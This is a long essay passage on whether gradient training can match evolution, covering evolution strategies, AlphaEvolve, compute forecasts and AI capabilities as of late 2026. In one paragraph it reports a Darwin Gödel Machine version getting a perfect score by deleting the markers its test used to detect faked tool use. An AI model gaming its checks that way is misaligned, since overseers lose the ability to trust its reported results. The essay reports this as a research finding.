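This comparison between evolution and gradient descent is unfair because the networks had different designs. The evolved network used whole numbers and a structure that Sarkar and his co-authors had chosen to suit their method. The other was trained with plain gradient descent, without the refinements that companies normally use. Both results are also poor compared with those of large language models, which get below 1 bit per character. Evolving the largest population took about 180 times as many hours of computing as gradient descent did on the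 same amount of text.

The method might be useful where text is scarce and computing is plentiful, or where a network contains parts that have no gradient. In fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown with this method, against 23% with gradient-based reinforcement learning on the same hardware for the same time. The method also raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33% after 12 hours on 32 processors. That model was too large for the gradient-based method on the available hardware.

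Sarkar and colleagues say the largest population in the 2017 experiments was 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues say it was 10,000. Whichever figure is right, it is puzzling that experiments used a million copies of a tiny network but only 30 of a model with billions of parameters, since one would expect the larger model to need more.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Part of the explanation is that evolution strategies don't need any copy to be an improvement. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the run, all 30 copies were worse than the network they came from, yet that network kept getting better.

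Suppose the original network solves 60% of the puzzles, one altered copy solves 50% and another solves 54%. Both changes lowered the score, but the second lowered it less, so its direction is probably better. The method moves the network a little towards the second copy and away from the first. This works because, with billions of parameters, random changes are all almost the same size. If the general damage from a change depends only on its size, it lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences between scores show which directions help.

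Dailey and his co-authors also calculated what the population size affects. In the simplest case, where the score changes at a constant rate in each direction, a step has these two parts on average:

- movement in the direction that raises the score fastest: α
- movement in irrelevant directions: α√((d − 1)/N)

Here d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Using more copies reduces the irrelevant movement without changing the useful movement.

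The irrelevant movement does harm only if the score falls in those directions. If T is the score's total downward curvature over all directions, the expected harm is about α²T/(2N). In the round-bowl example, every parameter mattered equally, so T would grow with the number of parameters and the method would need an enormous population or tiny steps. For a pretrained language model, the score seems to be nearly flat in most directions, so 30 copies make the harm small and adding more hardly helps. Dailey and colleagues measured the gain from a single step and found that it levelled off at about 30 copies.

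Earlier work had suggested the same kind of landscape. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting every parameter.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, traced this to pretraining. They made random changes to pretrained models of different sizes and counted how many improved performance on a task. The share rose steadily with model size. Near an untrained network, improvements were too rare to find by guessing. They then made 5,000 randomly changed versions of a pretrained model, kept the 50 best and chose each answer by a vote among them. In most of their tests, this matched or beat both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies given the same amount of training computation, although some of the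 gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

Evolution strategies can fine-tune a language model well largely because pretraining has already given it parameters that almost any search method can improve. The experiments provide little evidence about whether random variation could have produced those parameters, and EGGROLL's pretraining result suggests that doing so would take a great deal of compute.

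Evolution strategies are also less like natural selection than their name implies, because they average all the offspring of a generation into one new parent, which nature can't do. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps only its best offspring, on an artificial landscape of 128 parameters. When 32 or more of the parameters mattered, the genetic algorithm never found the best region, because even its best offspring were worse than their parents. A larger population hardly helped. When all 128 parameters mattered, evolution strategies found the region in all 24 runs, or in 18 of 24 when the landscape was rougher.

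### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random changes are inefficient when educated guesses are possible, so several recent systems use a language model to propose variations and a program or test to select among them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), applies evolution to computer code. It stores a population of programs with their scores. It gives language models some of the better programs to edit, scores the results with an automatic test, and adds them to the population. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, took 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported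 the results in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), applies evolution to the AI system itself. It starts with a programming assistant made of a language model and the code that directs it. The assistant edits that code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems the assistant solved on a standard test rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and sometimes branches off from weaker ones. Progress was slower without the archive, which is some evidence that broad exploration helps here too.

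The language model's parameters never changed, so the improvement came from better tools and procedures around it. By 2026, researchers had extended the idea to other kinds of work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the result. They also compare evolution with how OpenAI's agents worked on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents tried different approaches at once, shared partial results and built on the promising ones. OpenAI reported that the agents reached a solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 hours to write it out and verify it in the proof-checking language Lean. In the reported solution, the equations break down in a finite time under a smooth external force.

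Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to estimate the benefit of directed variation. In their model, individuals prepare for one of two kinds of season, and a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members preparing for each kind matches how often that kind occurs. In their main example, the frequency of one kind suddenly changes from 40% to 60%, and one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already suits the new conditions. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations the population takes to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by its poor adaptation. This requires closing nine tenths of the gap between its average behaviour and the best behaviour, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

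| Kind of evolution | What changes in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted lineage gains about 8% on the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closes a tenth of its remaining gap, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, it also tries a change that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but it tries ten changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

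Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare. Growing at 8% a generation, it takes well over a hundred generations to become common. When offspring inherit what their parents learned, the population can adapt without waiting for that lineage to spread, because a gap that shrinks by a tenth each generation falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 generations. This quantifies Pope's point about how much evolution loses when animals die without passing on what they have learned.

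The figures assume that every proposed change moves in the right direction and that a perfect judge picks the best one. These assumptions are generous, because real language models often propose changes that make things worse, and for an unsolved problem nobody may know which direction is right. The benefit of extra attempts is also limited. If no single change can close more than half of the gap, even a million attempts per generation can't close more than half of it before learning begins.

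When the judge has the wrong target, the agent-directed lineage approaches that target just as quickly, and more variants only get it there sooner. Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its creators had tried to stop it from pretending to have used tools, and one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect this. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects a wrong target because it acts on how well individuals actually do, but the correction can be very slow when the wrong target is close to the right one.

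These systems work best where a program can check the answer. They also depend on a language model that gradient descent trained on human writing, so their success isn't evidence that blind variation is enough. It does suggest that engineers can combine gradient descent with selection, using the trained model to make good guesses and selection to test them.

### Whether gradient training produces messier networks

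Two networks can perform equally well and still differ inside, as Hoy and colleagues' networks did. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) argue that it may matter whether a network comes from open-ended search or ordinary training. They suspect that gradient training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", in which a network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and mixes up ideas that should be separate (entangled).

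Kumar and his co-authors draw their evidence from networks that each produce a single picture, taking the position of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Nobody had set out to produce a particular image, but over many generations people found a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks with the same structure, starting from random parameters, to draw the same pictures. The results looked almost identical to the evolved pictures.

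The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, individual units responded to recognisable parts of the picture, and the same parts of the network produced the left and right sides. Changing one parameter could open the mouth or make an eye wink while the rest still looked like a skull. In the network trained by gradient descent, most units showed irregular patterns, and changing a single parameter tended to distort the whole image.

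If large models have the same fault, it could limit how well they generalise, have new ideas or learn further without damaging what they know. For instance, a model that had learned arithmetic in many separate fragments might do well on familiar sums and fail on slightly unusual ones. More training data could then hide the fault by covering more cases, but not fix it.

But three small networks are weak evidence for a claim about models with billions of parameters. Each was trained to reproduce one picture, so nothing in its training favoured learning what skulls have in common. A language model has to handle a vast number of different texts, and using the same internal computations for many of them is often the most efficient way to lower its loss. For large models, Kumar and his co-authors rely mainly on examples of inconsistent behaviour, which could have other causes.

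The comparison also changes several things at once. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew, people with an eye for symmetry guided them, and they had no target image. Any of these could explain their tidiness. An earlier experiment suggests that having a target is at least part of the problem. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to aim directly at images from Picbreeder. The algorithm generally failed to reproduce them, even though it used no gradients. Researchers could test whether gradients add to the problem by using gradient descent to train networks on a sequence of pictures like the one Picbreeder's visitors followed, then checking whether the networks' internal structure is tidier.

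## What trained AI systems have shown

We can test what the largest networks trained with gradient descent can do, whether or not their internals are disorganized. If general intelligence required a search on the scale of evolution's, systems trained with a tiny fraction of that computation shouldn't have broad abilities. They might excel at one thing, as a chess program does, but each new kind of task should need a new system.

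### How much computation training has used

Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. That is 14.3 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even if that growth continued, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would come about 20 years after Grok 4.

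In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that these included models that were the most capable available when they came out. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

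| Computation | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹ | Equivalent time for evolution, at 10²⁵ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain up to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10²⁴ | 17 | a tenth of a second |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | more than 15 | under 10 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.3 | 50 seconds |
| All the world's AI chips for a year | 6 × 10²⁹ | 11.2 | 17 hours |

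Epoch AI's figures for a model's training computation include only the final run, whereas evolution's total includes every lineage that died out. A fairer comparison would add the developers' experiments and failed designs, which can use more computation than the final run.

The last row limits how much difference this could make. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If all of them ran only experiments, they would need about 160 billion years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP. Companies have added many chips since that estimate, but ten times as many would reduce the gap by only one of its eleven orders of magnitude.

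### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive depended on how much computation it would need and how fast the computation available to engineers would grow. She measured this supply as effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, the same chips provide three times as much effective computation.

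Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared measured growth rates from Epoch AI with those that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson, had assumed. The forecast below for physical computation follows from the other two.

| | Forecast growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
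| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Over five years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies the supply by about 600, and 10.7-fold annual growth by about 140,000. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, the part of the model on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a network from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, which still have a lot of room for improvement, than on easy ones.

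With the measured figures, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Faster growth alone would have moved the date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which lowered the model's estimate of the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That assumption is much harder to check than a growth rate.

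Effective computation is also hard to measure, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A threefold yearly gain measured on today's runs might therefore be quite different for much smaller or larger ones.

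The report card tests how fast the supply grew, not the evolution anchor, which had a tenth of the weight in Cotra's forecast. Alexander reports that the result barely changes if we drop every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The evolution anchor is also an upper bound, so success with far less computation would be consistent with it. Only failure with 10⁴¹ FLOP would refute it, and nobody can afford that much computation.

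The lifetime anchor is easier to test. Grok 4 came out in 2025, after about five years in which training efficiency roughly tripled each year, so matching its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods would have taken roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. That is ten times the anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet Grok 4 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Given Davidson's caveat, this is modest evidence that training needs more compute than the lifetime anchor suggests, as Cotra expected when she gave it a weight of only 5%.

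Alexander also looked for the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected, and had found none by early 2026. The nearest thing was the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering. So far, progress has come mainly from larger training runs and many improvements to existing methods. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that 60% to 80% of it comes from better algorithms. Present methods could still stall, but people who think these methods lack some essential idea have to explain why they have kept improving without it.

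### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Mathematics provides some of the clearest tests, because a proof is either right or wrong and nobody can copy the solution to an unsolved problem. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. When its top tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the strongest models.

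Besides FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, AI has solved problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a Lean version of the proof. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

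To see how typical such results were, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It reports that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

In djbinder's check of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A fast computer can search for counterexamples by testing a great many candidates without much insight, but most of the AI results were of other kinds.

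In software, researchers often measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems' time horizons were still measured in hours but had almost reached a day. By the end of the year, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to say how much more, because models now complete most of the tasks in the older tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

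A model with a time horizon of a day may still be unable to replace an employee. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day-long task, it will finish a project of five such tasks in a row about 3% of the time, unless it detects its failures and tries again.

General-purpose language models can also control a body to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave several models ten tasks to perform with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is far from reliable, and simulation is more forgiving than the real world. But GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version of the model that nearly completed FrontierMath's top tier. If training towards a defined target produced only narrow abilities, mathematics and controlling a body should have required separate systems.

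Progress doesn't seem to have stalled either, though it should have if training had settled on an inferior design. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from the same month scores 186.3, according to 机器之心. However, such an index can only include abilities that people know how to test, and some of the clearest weaknesses are in abilities that are hard to test.

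### Where they fall short

Models often guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. At that rate, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly would give about 18 wrong answers and decline to answer about 12 questions.

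The rate varies widely between models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three are large trained language models, so the fault probably depends on their developers' choices and isn't a fixed limit of the method.

Judging research is a more serious weakness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do as well about one time in 25, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill. Three months later, Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored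 near chance and one below it.

These models are from the same generation as those that were resolving famous open problems. The most likely explanation is that correct proofs are far easier to reward in training than good judgement about research. The test is small and covers one field, and the human figure suggests that experts often disagree too. It is still some of the better evidence for the sceptic's case, because anyone with general intelligence has to choose what to work on without known answers to check against.

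Models also need far more data than people do. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives a reading speed of three to four words a second. Someone who read at that speed for 16 hours a day from birth to age 20 would read about 1.5 billion words. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 7,000 times as many. Real 20-year-olds have read and heard much less than 1.5 billion words.

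The comparison is somewhat unfair because children also see, touch and try things, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. But Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming suggest that people may also learn in a better way than models do.

How much this matters depends on the task. Developers can collect trillions of words and generate as many arithmetic problems as they want, but they can't collect a million examples of a new company's unwritten habits, or of research programmes whose outcomes took ten years to emerge. A model can learn some of this from a few examples in its input, but a person may still learn it better when experience is scarce and the task is unlike anything in the model's training.

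### What the systems inherit from human text

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to the table of training computation. Language models learn from text written by people, and evolution produced those people. A student who copies out a proof in an hour hasn't shown that it can be found in an hour. On this view, the computation behind Grok 4 should include the 10⁴¹ FLOP that evolution used to produce the people who wrote its training text.

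The objection is partly right, because the record of language models can't show how much computation general intelligence would need from scratch. The record therefore provides little support for the claim that engineers could have repeated evolution's achievement unaided.

But a sceptic who makes this objection concedes that gradient descent, with a defined target and no mass extinctions, can produce broad abilities once it has human text to learn from. Engineers have that text, so they don't need to repeat evolution. To maintain that training can't reach general intelligence, the sceptic has to argue that the text lacks something essential, perhaps the sense of which research is worth doing, and that engineers can't supply it in another way. That claim is narrower than the original one, and people can test it one ability at a time.

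Even if text passed on all the thinking humans have ever done, adding that to a model's training compute would leave most of the gap between it and the evolution anchor. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had performed 10²⁴ FLOP of thinking, which is generous because so many died young, the total would be 10³⁵ FLOP, a million times less than the anchor. The sceptic therefore has to argue that writing also carries traces of the much longer search that shaped the brain. It surely carries some, such as how people reason, what they notice and what they care about, but nobody knows how much of that search a model can recover from text.

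If models only inherited what was in the text, they should improve only as they get better at predicting it. We can check this because developers have begun to publish pretraining losses. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The table combines the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

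| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the ability to predict text hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than o1 or o3 but scored lower than both. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. All had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own measure, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

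Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Models such as o1 and o3 also use more computation on each answer, and the later stages of training can include examples and ratings from people.

DeepSeek-AI (2025) removed most of that human help in an experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a program could check, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, which nobody had demonstrated to it during this stage. Because the model had already read a great deal of human reasoning in pretraining, the experiment shows that rewards can greatly strengthen habits learned from text, but not whether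 those habits could have developed without it.

Engineers have trained some game-playing systems without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and the rules of Go, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games. In this case, a defined target was enough for superhuman play without human examples. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

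So only systems that began with human data have developed broad abilities. A sceptic could predict from this that reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to build on, will stop helping once problems are too hard for a model to solve with what it learned from people. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are the best evidence that AI is not limited to existing human knowledge, since no text contained their solutions. The proofs may still combine techniques that people invented, as most proofs by human mathematicians do.
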